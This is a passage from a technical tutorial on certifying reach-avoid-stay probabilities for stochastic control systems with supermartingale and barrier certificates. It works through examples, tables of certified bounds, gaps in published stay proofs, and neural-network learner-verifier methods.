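The true probability of reaching the target safely is 1. From |x| ≤ 1 the next state satisfies |x| ≤ 0.9, so the system never comes near the unsafe set, and the decrease in x² shows that it reaches the target with probability 1. For this same system, the first certificate allows a probability of up to 1/9 of entering the unsafe set, and the second allows up to 1/81.

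| Function V | Expected change at the target's edge | Lowest unsafe value | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.0400 → 0.0289 | 9 | 0.889 |
| x⁴ | 0.00160 → 0.00119 | 81 | 0.988 |
| x⁶ | 0.0000640 → 0.0000574 | 729 | 0.9986 |
| x⁸ | 0.00000256 → 0.00000302 | 6,561 | none |
| x² + 500·max(\|x\| − 1, 0) | 0.0400 → 0.0289 | 1,009 | 0.9990 |

A steeper function takes values that are further apart at the start and in the unsafe region, but it also gives more weight to outward gusts. At the edge of the target, x⁸ rises on average, so it violates condition 4 and cannot be used to certify a probability. The last function avoids this problem by staying flat near the target and adding a steep penalty beyond |x| = 1. The penalty never rises, because the system moves inwards from every state where the penalty applies. Replacing 500 with a larger number can bring the certified probability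 arbitrarily close to 1.

Shrinking the target can also lower the bound without changing the true risk. With a target of |x| ≤ 0.1, x² still works but x⁴ does not, so an engineer who tries only these two functions sees the bound drop from 0.988 to 0.889, even though the true probability is still 1. The same can happen when an engineer shrinks the target to match the arrival set of a stay bound.

A worst-case proof would easily show that this system is safe, but not that it reaches the target, because x would settle at 0.5 if w were 0.1 at every step. The best proof here uses worst-case reasoning for safety and x² for arrival, which together show that the system reaches the target safely with probability 1.

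A certified probability is a poor way to rank controllers. A policy with a bound of 0.95 may be safer than one with a bound of 0.99 if the search for a certificate went better for the second. Žikelić and colleagues certified 93.3% for a two-dimensional linear system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. They also tried a simpler method that searches for a function proving arrival, ignoring the unsafe set, and then calculates the bound from the ratio of the function's levels. It gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third. In another experiment, they cut the policies' initial training from 100 rounds to 20, and the bound for the linear system was higher, at 96.7%. Their method adjusts the policy and the certificate together, so the figures do not show which of the two improved.

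### Continuous time

In continuous time there is no next step, so the condition concerns the expected rate at which V changes. For a system dX = f dt + g dW with one state variable, this rate is

LV(x) = f(x)V′(x) + ½g(x)²V″(x)

The operator L is called the generator. Its first term is the effect of the drift, and its second is the effect of the noise. Noise raises the average of V wherever V curves upwards, because a random move in the direction that increases V adds more than an equal move the other way removes. With several state variables, the gradient of V and its matrix of second derivatives replace V′ and V″.

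Suppose that V is non-negative, at most α on the initial set and at least β on the unsafe set, and that LV ≤ −c outside the target wherever V is below β. The argument above then carries over, and the probability of reaching the target safely is at least

1 − α/β

The discrete-time conditions correspond to α = 1 and β = 1/(1 − p). Neustroev and colleagues bound the reach stage with a ratio of this kind.

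A continuous-time analogue of the example is dX = −0.2X dt + 0.05 dW, with the same three sets. For V = x², the generator gives −0.4x² + 0.0025, which is at most −0.0135 outside the target, so the certified probability is again 0.889. For V = x⁴, the generator gives −0.8x⁴ + 0.015x², which is also negative outside the target, and the certified probability rises to 0.988. This system can crash because Brownian noise is unbounded. With a single state variable, the crash probability has an exact formula, which gives a value below 10⁻²⁷⁰ from x = 1, while the x⁴ certificate bounds it only by 1/81.

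A continuous-time bound also covers what happens between the policy's decisions. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and acts ten times a second moves a metre per step, so a discrete-time model could place it on opposite sides of a cable at consecutive steps without recording a collision. A verifier working in discrete time can allow for this by enlarging the unsafe set by the greatest distance the drone can cover in a step.

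### The decay factor

Ville's inequality does not account for the time a trajectory needs to reach the unsafe set, during which V falls on average. In their 2023 paper on chains of tasks, Žikelić and colleagues use this time to improve the bound. They require V to fall by a proportion instead of a fixed amount, so that outside the target its expected next value is at most γV(x) for some γ below 1. V must also stay above some minimum m > 0 outside the target. Every function that meets the original four conditions also meets these for a suitable γ and m, so the engineer does not need to find a new one.

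Write λ for the unsafe level 1/(1 − p). Dividing V by γᵗ at step t cancels the expected fall, and the result is still a supermartingale until the trajectory stops. If V cannot reach λ in fewer than N steps, the rescaled process must be at least λ/γᴺ when V gets there. By Ville's inequality, the success probability is then at least

1 − γᴺ/λ

To find N, the verifier needs the longest step the system can take (Δ) and the steepest slope of V (L_V). V can rise by at most L_V·Δ per step, so N is (λ − 1)/(L_V·Δ), rounded down.

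In the discrete-time example with V = x², the worst value of γ outside the target is 0.723, the steepest slope is 6 and the longest step is 0.7. This gives N = 1 and raises the bound from 0.889 to 0.920. With V = x⁴, the bound rises from 0.988 to 0.991. The engineer has to calculate γ directly to get this benefit, because the general formula for converting a fixed fall into a proportional one, γ = (λ − c)/λ, gives 0.9988 for x² and leaves the bound almost unchanged.

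Žikelić and colleagues illustrate the gain with γ = 0.99, a slope of 5 and steps of 0.1. Their formula gives 0.917 at λ = 10 and 0.9986 at λ = 100, compared with 0.9 and 0.99 under the old bound. Their table has slightly higher figures because it uses N = 2λ instead of 2(λ − 1). They conclude that a success probability of 99.9% requires a λ of about 100, compared with 1,000 under the old bound.

This comparison is too favourable because it keeps the slope at 5 while λ grows. V must rise from 1 to λ between the initial set and the unsafe set, so a higher λ needs a steeper function. N cannot exceed the number of maximum-length steps that fit between the two sets, whatever the value of λ. The slope and step size come from the nine-room building, which measures three units by three. With a slope of 5, V can rise by at most 30 between opposite corners, so it could not reach 100 or 1,000 there.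 If the nearest wall were half a unit from the start, N would be at most 5 and the decay factor would reduce the permitted failure probability by only about 5%. The improvement is large only when the unsafe set is many steps away or V falls quickly.

### Certificates that can approach the true probability

Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, starts from the exact success probability. As a function of the state, this probability is 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set. Everywhere else it equals its own expected value after one step, a relation known as a Bellman equation. Xue replaces the equalities with inequalities. A function v that is bounded on the safe states is a certificate if v(x) ≤ 1 in the target, v(x) ≤ 0 in the unsafe set, and elsewhere

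v(x) ≤ E[v(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x]

If the system is certain to eventually reach the target or fail, v is at most the exact probability of reaching the target safely from every state, so its value at the start is a valid lower bound. The exact probability itself meets the conditions on v, so if it is at least p at the start, some certificate proves this.

A reach-avoid supermartingale V becomes a function of this kind when the verifier sets v = 1 − (1 − p)V. In the discrete-time example, V = x² gives v = 1 − x²/9, which is 0.889 at x = 1 and 0.972 at x = 0.5. The same certificate therefore gives a higher bound for runs that start closer to the target.

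The assumption that the system cannot linger is essential. If a drone hovers forever at one point outside the landing zone, setting v = 1 at that point satisfies the inequality, because the expected next value is also 1, yet the drone never arrives. Xue's second condition removes the assumption by multiplying the expected value by a discount γ below 1. Setting v = 1 then violates the inequality, because 1 is greater than γ. However, the discount also lowers the bound, because an arrival at step t counts as only γᵗ of a success. For a drone that always arrives safely at step 300, the condition can certify a probability of at most 0.741 with γ = 0.999 and at most 0.970 with γ = 0.9999.

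Xue proves that, for a single starting state and any p strictly below the true probability, a certificate of this second kind exists when γ is close enough to 1. With infinitely many starting states, one value of γ may not be close enough for all of them, and Cao and colleagues describe whether a common certificate exists as an open question.

These results do not make certificates easy to find, because the function that Xue proves exists is the exact success probability or a discounted version of it, which the verifier could not calculate. A polynomial of fixed degree or a small neural network may not approximate that function closely.

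### The methods on the same systems

Cao and colleagues compare five sets of conditions on four small systems. One set uses a pair of functions, one to bound the probability of ever leaving the safe set and one to prove arrival. This pair works only if the system has some chance of remaining safe forever. With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, every trajectory eventually leaves, so the pair cannot certify any positive probability, even if nearly every run reaches the target first. The pair suits targets that the system can stay in permanently. The other four sets are the two versions of the reach-avoid supermartingale, Xue's discounted condition, and a 2021 condition by Xue and co-authors, which also uses two functions but does not require permanent safety.

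For systems with polynomial dynamics, Cao and colleagues searched for polynomial certificates by convex optimisation. On the first system, Xue's discounted condition certified a probability of 0.15 with polynomials of degree 8, 0.50 with degree 10 and 0.65 with degree 16. On the second, a predator-prey model, the pair that requires permanent safety failed to certify 0.60 with degree 8 but certified 0.85 with degree 10. In both cases, the certified probability rose because the search covered more functions. A search for small neural network certificates found none for either system.

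All five conditions were compared using neural networks on the third system, a linear one based on an example from Žikelić and colleagues. Each network had two hidden layers of four or eight units each, except that the second function in the 2021 condition always used eight.

| Conditions | 0.6, layers of four | 0.8, layers of four | 0.8, layers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair requiring permanent safety | not found | not found | not found |
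| Supermartingale, fixed fall | found | not found | found |
| Supermartingale, proportional fall | found | not found | found |
| Xue's discounted condition | found | found | found |
| Two-function condition of 2021 | found | found | found |

The true probability of reaching the target safely is 1 for this system. The first coordinate starts within 0.15 of zero and the second within 0.1. Even with the worst noise, they are within 0.105 and 0.065 after one step, and within 0.08 and 0.05 after two. The target is everything within 0.1 in both coordinates, so every run reaches it in at most two steps and stays far from the unsafe states beyond 0.6. The "not found" entries at 0.8 in the table are therefore due to the conditions or the search, which Cao and colleagues limited to ten rounds. They warn that this kind of search depends heavily on the choice of network, so the table is better evidence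 that the conditions differ in practice than of how they rank.

### Deadlines and time-varying certificates

The bounds so far set no time limit, but the drone has to arrive within 600 steps. Suppose the operator splits the reach allowance of 0.03 into 0.025 for crashes and 0.005 for late arrivals. Under the original conditions, the expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/c, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the drone is still in flight after 600 steps is at most 1/(600c). Reducing this bound to 0.005 requires c = 1/3, which no real approach could satisfy because the drone would have to stop within three steps (0.3 seconds) on average.

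A proportional fall in V works much better. The expected value of V after n steps, counting flights that have ended as zero, is at most γⁿ. Every flight still in progress has a V of at least m, so the probability of still being in flight is at most γⁿ/m. If m = 0.01, the drone meets the 0.005 limit when V falls by about 1.7% per step on average. In the discrete-time example with V = x², the probability of not having arrived after 30 steps is at most 0.0015, so adding a deadline at that point lowers the bound only from 0.889 to 0.887.

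A more direct method is to let the certificate depend on the time as well as the state, as Mazouz and colleagues do in their 2026 paper. In its simplest form, a time-varying certificate v(t, x) meets Xue's first set of conditions, with v(t+1, ·) in place of v on the right-hand side of the inequality. It must also be zero or less outside the target at the deadline H. Then v(0, x) is a lower bound on the probability of arriving safely by the deadline. For the example with H = 30, one such function is

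v(t, x) = 1 − x²/9 − 25 · 0.7234³⁰⁻ᵗ · x²

which gives 0.887 at t = 0 and x = 1, the same figure as before.

The deadline ends every run, so a time-varying certificate needs neither a discount nor the assumption that the system cannot linger. It also avoids the difficulty with infinitely many starting states, because the exact probability of success in the remaining time meets all the conditions and is a single function that covers every start. A drone 20 metres from the pad is in a good position with 50 seconds left and has almost no chance with one second left. A time-varying certificate can give these situations different values, but one that depends only on the state cannot. However, the verifier has to check the inequality at all 600 steps, or treat time as an additional variable, instead of checking one inequality for the whole flight.

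## Bounding the probability of staying in the target

A reach-avoid certificate only has to fall on average until the system reaches the target, so it doesn't bound what happens afterwards. To bound the probability of staying, the verifier also needs a condition that holds inside the target. Two published certificates get this condition wrong by leaving out the centre of the target, so they can falsely certify that a system stays when it is certain to leave.

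### One certificate for both stages

Neustroev and colleagues use a single function V for both stages of a continuous-time system and call it a reach-avoid-stay certificate. It has four levels, α_S < β_S < α_RA < β_RA, and must meet six conditions, in which LV is again the expected rate of change of V:

1. V ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V ≤ α_RA in every initial state.
3. V ≥ β_RA in every unsafe state.
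4. Outside the target, wherever V ≤ β_RA, LV is at most −ζ for some ζ > 0.
5. Every state with V ≤ β_S lies in the target.
6. Inside the target, wherever V is between α_S and β_RA, LV is at most −ξ for some ξ > 0.

Their theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α_RA/β_RA of reaching the target safely and at least 1 − α_S/β_S of staying there forever. In their experiments, they train the network with levels of 0.0225, 0.9, 1 and 40.

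The reach half of the theorem uses the same argument as other reach-avoid certificates, except that the proof keeps tracking V after the system enters the target, until V falls to α_S. By condition 5, this can happen only inside the target. Condition 6 ensures that V keeps decreasing on average until then, so this half of the theorem is sound.

For the stay stage, Neustroev and colleagues apply Ville's inequality again from the moment the system enters the target. They use α_S as the starting value of V and β_S as the level V must reach before the system can leave.

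### Repeated attempts to leave

This stay bound can cover only runs that arrive, and even for those the proof has a serious gap. Ville's inequality requires that V never rises on average, and the proof shows this only up to the moment of arrival. After that, the system is in the innermost region, where V is below α_S and none of the six conditions limits LV. The system can return to the edge of this region any number of times, and each return is another chance for it to leave the target.

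Take the system dX = −X dt + 0.5 dW with the target |x| ≤ 1, the initial set |x| ≤ 2 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 10. Let V = x², with α_S = 0.16 and β_S = 1. Then LV = 0.25 − 2x², which is at most −0.07 wherever x² ≥ 0.16, so V meets all six conditions. The formula gives a probability of 0.84 for staying in the target forever, but the system leaves with probability 1, because it has at least some fixed positive probability of leaving within the next unit of time from every state in the target. Starting from x = 0, it takes about 27 time units on average to leave, by the standard exit-time formula.

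Suppose an excursion begins whenever |x| rises from 0.4 to 0.5. V is then 0.25, and the decrease condition limits the chance of reaching |x| = 1 before returning to 0.4 to at most (0.25 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.107. The exact chance is 0.029. Because the excursions never stop, even this small chance accumulates, and after a hundred excursions the chance that the system is still in the target is about 5%.

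This example breaks the paper's assumption that the noise vanishes at an equilibrium, but the assumption does not close the gap. The system

dX = (X − 10X³) dt + X dW

satisfies it at x = 0. (Replacing the cubic term with a linear one far from the target also satisfies the paper's smoothness assumptions and changes nothing here.) With the same V and the same levels, LV = 3x² − 20x⁴, which is at most −0.032 wherever x² ≥ 0.16, so the formula again gives 0.84. Close to zero, however, the drift pushes outwards and the system never settles. From any state except zero itself, it is certain to leave the target, after about 750 time units on average from x = 0.4.

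The gap affects the paper's pendulum benchmark. Constant noise disturbs the pendulum's angular velocity, and the target allows speeds of up to 4 radians per second. From any state in the target, the noise has at least a fixed positive chance of pushing the speed above 4 within the next second. The true probability of staying forever is therefore zero, however weak the noise, but the paper reports a certificate for 0.9. In the other benchmark, geometric Brownian motion, the noise is proportional to the state and the policy pulls the state towards zero. The state's squared distance from zero falls on average everywhere except at zero, so the state can stay in the target forever.

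### Closing the gap

The fix is to require LV ≤ 0 wherever V is below β_S, including the innermost region. V then cannot rise on average at any time between arrival and departure, so Ville's inequality applies, and the probability of leaving is at most α_S/β_S starting from any state in the inner set. The joint bound of 0.81 for two levels of 0.9 depends on this condition.

Making the noise in the first example proportional to the state gives dX = −X dt + 0.5X dW. For V = x², LV = −1.75x², which is never positive, so the bound of 0.84 holds for every start with |x| ≤ 0.4. The exact probability from |x| = 0.4 is 0.9997, and V = |x|⁹ certifies it. With constant noise, no function can meet the repaired condition with α_S below β_S, because such a function would prove that the system has a positive probability of staying in the target forever, and that probability is zero.

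A condition of this kind appeared before the certificate of Neustroev and colleagues. Meng and Liu (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Probabilistic Reach-Avoid-Stay Specifications using Stochastic Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, study continuous-time systems with random noise and an additional bounded push whose direction nobody knows. Their function V is zero on a closed set A and grows with the distance from it. At every other state within some distance R of A, LV must be negative for every permitted push. For any r up to R, let v_r be a lower bound on V at distance r from A. A system that starts closer than r then remains within r forever and converges to A with probability at least

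1 − (largest initial value of V) / v_r

If no unsafe state lies within r of A, this one figure covers avoiding, reaching and eventually staying. However, the noise must vanish where the system settles. In the case study, a model of a jet engine compressor, the noise is proportional to the distance from equilibrium. To keep that system away from its unsafe set, Meng and Liu add functions that grow without limit at the edge of the set, and they warn that these can require impulse-like control signals.

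### Staying for a finite time

A drone that has to hover for ten minutes in constant turbulence needs a different bound. Suppose that V is non-negative, that it is at least β when the system leaves the target, and that inside the target it rises on average by no more than c per unit of time. Then

P(the system leaves by time T) ≤ (V(x₀) + cT) / β

The proof adds c(T − t) to V at each time t. The sum cannot rise on average, because the added term shrinks at least as fast as V is expected to grow. The sum starts at V(x₀) + cT and is at least β if the system leaves before T, so the bound follows from Ville's inequality. The same proof works in discrete time, with c as the largest expected rise in V per step. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) describes conditions of this type, called c-martingale conditions,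 as standard for finite horizons.

The drone's stay stage has 6,000 steps and an allowance of 0.02. If V is at most 0.01β throughout the arrival set, half the allowance remains for the hover itself, so V may rise by at most about 1.7 millionths of β per step on average.

The choice of V matters as much here as in the reach stage. For dX = −X dt + 0.5 dW, starting at x = 0 with the target |x| ≤ 1, V = x² gives c = 0.25 and V = x⁴ gives c = 0.141.

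| Stay time | Bound on leaving, V = x² | Bound on leaving, V = x⁴ | Best possible V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.073 |
| 4 | none | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 10 | none | none | 0.36 |

The last column is the stay time divided by the average time that the system takes to leave. No function V can give a smaller bound, because V has to climb from V(x₀) to β before the system leaves. If V climbs by at most c per unit of time, that takes at least (β − V(x₀))/c on average. A drone can therefore meet an allowance of 0.02 over 600 seconds by this method only if it takes at least 30,000 seconds on average, or more than eight hours, to leave the box.

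Enlarging the target makes this requirement easier to meet, because the average time before the state leaves grows very quickly with the target's size. Widening the target in this example from |x| ≤ 1 to |x| ≤ 1.75 raises that average from 27 to about 55,000 time units. The best possible bound on the probability of leaving within 600 units is then 0.011. The function e^(3.3x²) gives a bound of 0.033 over that time, while x² gives none.

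The bound also improves if V tends to fall when it is high. Suppose that LV ≤ −kV + c inside the target, with k at least c/β. The quantity (1 − V/β)·e^(−c(T−t)/β) then never falls on average, and it is zero or less when the system leaves. It follows that

P(the system stays until T) ≥ (1 − V(x₀)/β) · e^(−cT/β)

For V = x² in the original example, k = 2 and c = 0.25, so the probability of staying for four time units is at least 0.37, while the simpler formula gives no useful bound for that duration.

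### When a system can stay forever

With bounded disturbances, a system can sometimes stay in its target forever even though the noise never dies out. Wu and colleagues consider discrete-time systems with known, continuous dynamics and independent disturbances from a compact (closed and bounded) set. The disturbances have full support on this set, so values close to any given point in it have positive probability. For a compact region, Wu and colleagues prove that the system has a positive probability of staying forever from at least one state if and only if the region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance.

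One direction is immediate, because the system stays in the region from any state in a robust invariant set. For the other direction, suppose the system has a positive probability of staying from some state. On the runs that do stay, this probability, recalculated from the current state at each step, approaches 1. Since the region is compact and the dynamics are continuous, this probability must be exactly 1 for some state. The states with probability 1 form a closed set that the system leaves with probability zero. If one disturbance could push the system out of this set, so could every disturbance close enough to it. Those disturbances together have positive probability, which would contradict the zero probability of leaving, so the set is robust invariant.

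In the discrete-time example from the reach stage, x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t) with w between −0.1 and 0.1, a constant w of 0.1 carries x towards 0.5. No subset of the target |x| ≤ 0.2 is therefore robustly invariant, and the probability of staying in the target forever is zero. The region |x| ≤ 0.5 is robustly invariant, so a system that starts in it stays there with probability 1. If the region is reduced to |x| ≤ 0.49, the probability of staying in it forever is zero.

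In practice, a stay in |x| ≤ 0.49 is just as good. Starting from x = 0, the system leaves this set only after a long run of disturbances that are nearly all close to the maximum, and the probability of such a run within 6,000 steps is below 10⁻¹⁶. The absence of a robust invariant set rules out a permanent stay, but a ten-minute stay is not necessarily risky.

To find a robust invariant set, Wu and colleagues search for a function v that is negative outside the region and satisfies v(x(t+1)) ≥ γv(x(t)) for every state in the region and every disturbance, with γ between 0 and 1. If v ≥ 0 now, then v ≥ 0 at the next step, so the system never leaves the set of states where v ≥ 0. For the region |x| ≤ 0.5, the function v = 0.25 − x² with γ = 0.8 satisfies both conditions.

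If the reach stage ends inside such a set, ε_S is zero and the reach bound is also the joint bound. The search for the set uses only the range of the disturbances, not their distribution, so it needs no samples and δ_S is also zero. The guarantee depends on the range being right, since one gust outside it can push the system out of the target.

### Staying from arrival and staying eventually

"Reaches the target and stays" can mean that the system stays from its first arrival, or from some later time after leaving and returning. The two probabilities can be very different. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a gambler who wins €1 with probability 0.51 and loses €1 with probability 0.49. Starting with €50, the gambler has probability 0.806 of eventually holding at least €100 for good without ever falling below €10. The requirement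 is stricter if the stay must begin when the gambler first holds a particular amount.

| The stay begins at the first | Chance of getting there safely | Chance of then never falling below €100 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.828 | 0.039 | 0.03 |
| €150 | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.70 |
| €200 | 0.806 | 0.982 | 0.79 |

A gambler who has just reached €100 will almost certainly drop to €99 at some point, since one lost bet is enough. The target is the same in every row, and only the arrival set changes. Moving the arrival set further inside the target lowers the probability of reaching it only slightly, and raises the joint probability from 3% to 79%.

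This step is essential in continuous time. In *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations*, Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out that a noisy trajectory can cross a boundary infinitely often immediately after reaching it. If the noise acts across the edge of the target, the probability of staying from the first moment of entry is therefore zero. They instead count the system as "in" from when it reaches an inner set until it reaches a separate set further out. The levels α_S and β_S of Neustroev and colleagues define a similar pair of sets. The certificates of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues exist exactly when a requirement holds with probability 1 from a given start, so they do not provide a bound for a stay stage that sometimes fails.

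In Meng and Liu's formal definition, the stay begins when the system first enters the target. Their theorem proves convergence, which supports a stay from some later time, or from entry into a smaller set for which the verifier has a separate bound. An eventual stay is not enough for the drone, because it could leave the box ten times before settling, and the operator would have no deadline for its last return.

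Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, aim to prove an eventual stay with probability 1. Earlier work had assumed that the system cannot leave the region once it has entered, and they set out to remove that assumption. Their certificate V is non-negative and falls by a fixed amount on average wherever V ≥ M. Outside the region, V must be at least M + L_V·Δ + d, where Δ is the longest step, L_V is the steepest slope of V and d is a positive margin. One step from a state with V ≤ M can raise V to at most M + L_V·Δ, so V must still climb by d against its tendency to fall before the system can leave. They conclude that each departure has a probability of at most

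p = (M + L_V·Δ) / (M + L_V·Δ + d)

The probability of N departures would then be at most pᴺ, which approaches zero.

This argument has the same gap. No condition applies where V is below M, so p bounds only the chance of leaving the region before V next falls below M, and V can rise back above M any number of times. Consider a system that moves 0.5 towards zero at each step, or all the way if it is closer than that, and then adds a disturbance drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Let V = |x|, M = 1.5 and d = 1, and let the region be |x| < 4. The longest step is 1.5, and V falls by 0.5 on average wherever |x| ≥ 1.5, so every condition holds and p is 0.75. But a run of disturbances close to 1 or −1 can carry the system out from any state in the region, and the probability of such a run is always above a fixed positive value, so the system leaves the region infinitely often.

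The equivalence proved by Wu and colleagues explains why the older assumption is hard to remove. Under their conditions on the disturbances, the probability of eventually staying in a compact region is zero unless the region, or some smaller set inside it, is closed under the dynamics.

### Bounding the whole property at once

A verifier can also bound the probability of meeting the whole requirement directly, without combining two figures. Abate and colleagues do this with two proofs. They look for a region I of the state space, called a stochastic invariant, and a non-negative function V₀ that never rises on average inside I and is at least 1 outside it. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a system starting at x₀ ever leaves I is at most V₀(x₀). The second proof shows that runs that stay in I meet the requirement with probability 1, so the whole requirement holds with probability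 at least 1 − V₀(x₀).

The rule covers requirements that do not depend on any finite number of initial steps, such as "eventually stays in the target". Reaching a target once does depend on those steps, but the verifier can extend the state to record whether the system has visited the target.

Abate and colleagues illustrate the rule with the probability that a gambler who starts with €10, and wins each €1 bet with probability 0.51, eventually loses everything. The true value is 0.6703. They take I to be all fortunes below some limit y, and V₀ to be the exact probability of reaching y before zero. While the gambler is in I and still has money, the distance to y shrinks by €0.02 per bet on average, so the gambler must eventually either go broke or reach y. The certified probability is about 0.62 with y = 50, 0.66 with y = 100 and 0.6702 with y = 200. The bound at y = 50 is lower than the true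 value because it leaves out gamblers who reach €50 and later lose everything, which happens to 13.5% of those who reach €50.

They also prove that there is always a region that makes the loss as small as desired, and that in a finite system some region gives the exact probability. As with Xue's conditions for the reach stage, such a region may still be hard to find.

The same method gives 0.806 for the gambler who must eventually hold at least €100. V₀ = (49/51)^(x−9) is the exact probability of ever falling to €9. The second proof uses the function 1 − e^(−x), which falls on average at every bet, and by at least a fixed amount whenever the gambler holds €100 or less. Since the function cannot go below zero, the gambler can spend only a finite number of bets in that range. The fortune may still drop below €100 and recover many times, so the proof certifies only an eventual stay.

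*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) also combines a safety proof with a probability-1 proof. It first translates the requirement into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads the run and accepts it if certain machine states recur forever. For "eventually always in the target", the proof determines when the machine stops waiting and commits, after which leaving the target even once causes permanent rejection. Choosing when to commit serves the same purpose as choosing an arrival set, and it is best to wait until the system is well inside the target.

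Their safety function V_safe starts at η or lower, where η is negative, and is zero or more in every rejecting state. Until it reaches zero, it must fall by at least ε per step on average, and its change at each step must lie in an interval of length M. The probability of satisfying the whole requirement is then at least

1 − e^(8ηε/M²)

Here ε is a rate of decrease, not an allowed probability of failure. The exponential can make the bound very tight. For the gambler who starts with €50 and must never fall below €10, V_safe = 9 − x gives η = −41, ε = 0.02 and M = 2. The bound is then 1 − e^(−1.64), or about 0.806, which matches the exact probability to three decimal places.

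The fixed decrease is a drawback for a hover because V_safe has to keep falling even after the system has settled, and a function that is bounded below on the target cannot fall forever. The certificate can therefore cover a stay in a bounded box only if V_safe has no lower limit there. This rules out polynomials, the functions that Henzinger and colleagues search over. The stochastic invariants of Abate and colleagues avoid the problem because V₀ only must not increase.

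## Training a certificate and checking it by computer

A person can check a certificate such as x² by hand, but a policy with thousands of weights usually needs a more flexible function. Engineers therefore train a second neural network as V and use a program to check the inequalities. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates the proof rule, which lists the inequalities, from the certificate, which must satisfy them. Training can use random samples as long as the final check is rigorous.

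### The learner-verifier loop

Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, describe the standard procedure for discrete-time systems:

1. Train a first policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward in the target and a penalty in the unsafe set.
2. Lay a grid over the state space and take training points from the initial set, the unsafe set and the states outside the target.
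3. Train V to reduce a loss that measures violations. An initial point adds to the loss if V is above 1 there, and an unsafe point adds to it if V is below 1/(1 − p). At points outside the target, the program samples some disturbances, averages V over the resulting next states and penalises V if it does not fall enough.
4. Check the inequalities on every cell of the grid.
5. If a cell fails, split it or add its points to the training set, and return to step 3.

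The network's last layer can only output non-negative numbers, so V ≥ 0 needs no check. The engineer can train the policy in the same steps as V, or keep the policy fixed and train only V. The loop may never end, since a new round of training can make V worse.

Step 4 needs the average of V over the disturbances, or an upper bound on it. No general formula exists for the average of a neural network such as V, so the program computes an upper bound. It divides the disturbances into cells as well, multiplies the probability of each cell by an upper bound on V for the disturbances in that cell, and adds up the results.

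### One cell, checked by hand

Take the earlier system x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), with w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and a network with two hidden units:

V(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − max(x − 0.6, 0)

The program has to show that V falls on average from every state between 0.5 and 0.7.

Interval bound propagation passes ranges rather than single numbers through the network. On this cell, the first hidden unit lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0 and 0.1. V is therefore at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 and at most 2 × 0.7 − 0 = 1.4. The true range is 1.0 to 1.3. The lower bound is loose because it combines the first unit's value at x = 0.5 with the second unit's value at x = 0.7.

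At the centre of the cell, x = 0.6, the expected next value of V is 0.96. To cover the other states, the program adds a margin based on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how steep a function can be. The slope of V is at most 2, and the next state changes by 0.8 for each unit of x, so the expected next value changes by at most 1.6 per unit of x. No state in the cell is more than 0.1 from the centre, so the margin is 0.16. The cell passes if 0.96 + 0.16 = 1.12 is less than the lower bound on V.

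| Cell | Expected next value at the centre | Margin | Lower bound on V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.960 | 0.16 | 0.90 | fails |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.880 | 0.08 | 1.00 | passes |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.039 | 0.08 | 1.10 | fails |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 1.000 | 0.04 | 1.15 | passes |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 1.076 | 0.04 | 1.20 | passes |

V falls by at least 0.18 on average from every state in the original cell, so both failures come from loose bounds, and splitting the cell fixes them. If V failed to fall at a centre point even without the margin, splitting would not help, and the point would go back to the learner as a counterexample.

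The margins here use the true maximum slope of 2. Computing this slope is intractable for a large network, so programs use an upper bound. The usual method multiplies one number per layer and gives 4 for this network, which would make even the cell from 0.5 to 0.6 fail. Badings and colleagues weight each hidden unit by its effect on the output, which lowers the bound to 3. They also use the fact that max(x, 0) is the average of x and |x|, and together the two improvements lower the bound to exactly 2.

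### Logarithmic certificates

Certifying a higher success probability requires much larger margins. For a probability of 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 in the initial set to at least a million in the unsafe set, so it must be very steep somewhere. Using a single Lipschitz constant then makes the margin large everywhere.

Badings and colleagues train the network to output U = log V instead. The unsafe level drops from a million to 13.8, and the decrease condition becomes

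log E[exp(U(x(t+1)))] < U(x(t))

A limit on the slope of U, the logarithm of V, lets the program bound the percentage by which V changes across a cell, so the margin is small where V is small. In one example, the required probability is 0.9999 and V is at least 148 throughout a cell. The ordinary margin is 200, so the cell cannot pass, because the expected next value would have to be negative. With the logarithm, the cell passes if the expected next value at its centre is below 145.5. To match this, the ordinary test would need cells more than 60 times narrower in each dimension, which in two dimensions means over 3,600 times as many cells.

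The experiments tested seven success probabilities from 0.8 to 0.999999, with ten runs for each and a limit of 30 minutes per run. The table lists the highest probability at which at least eight of the ten runs succeeded.

| Two-dimensional task | Neither improvement | Tighter slope bounds | Logarithm | Both | Mean time with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 42 s |
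| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 137 s |

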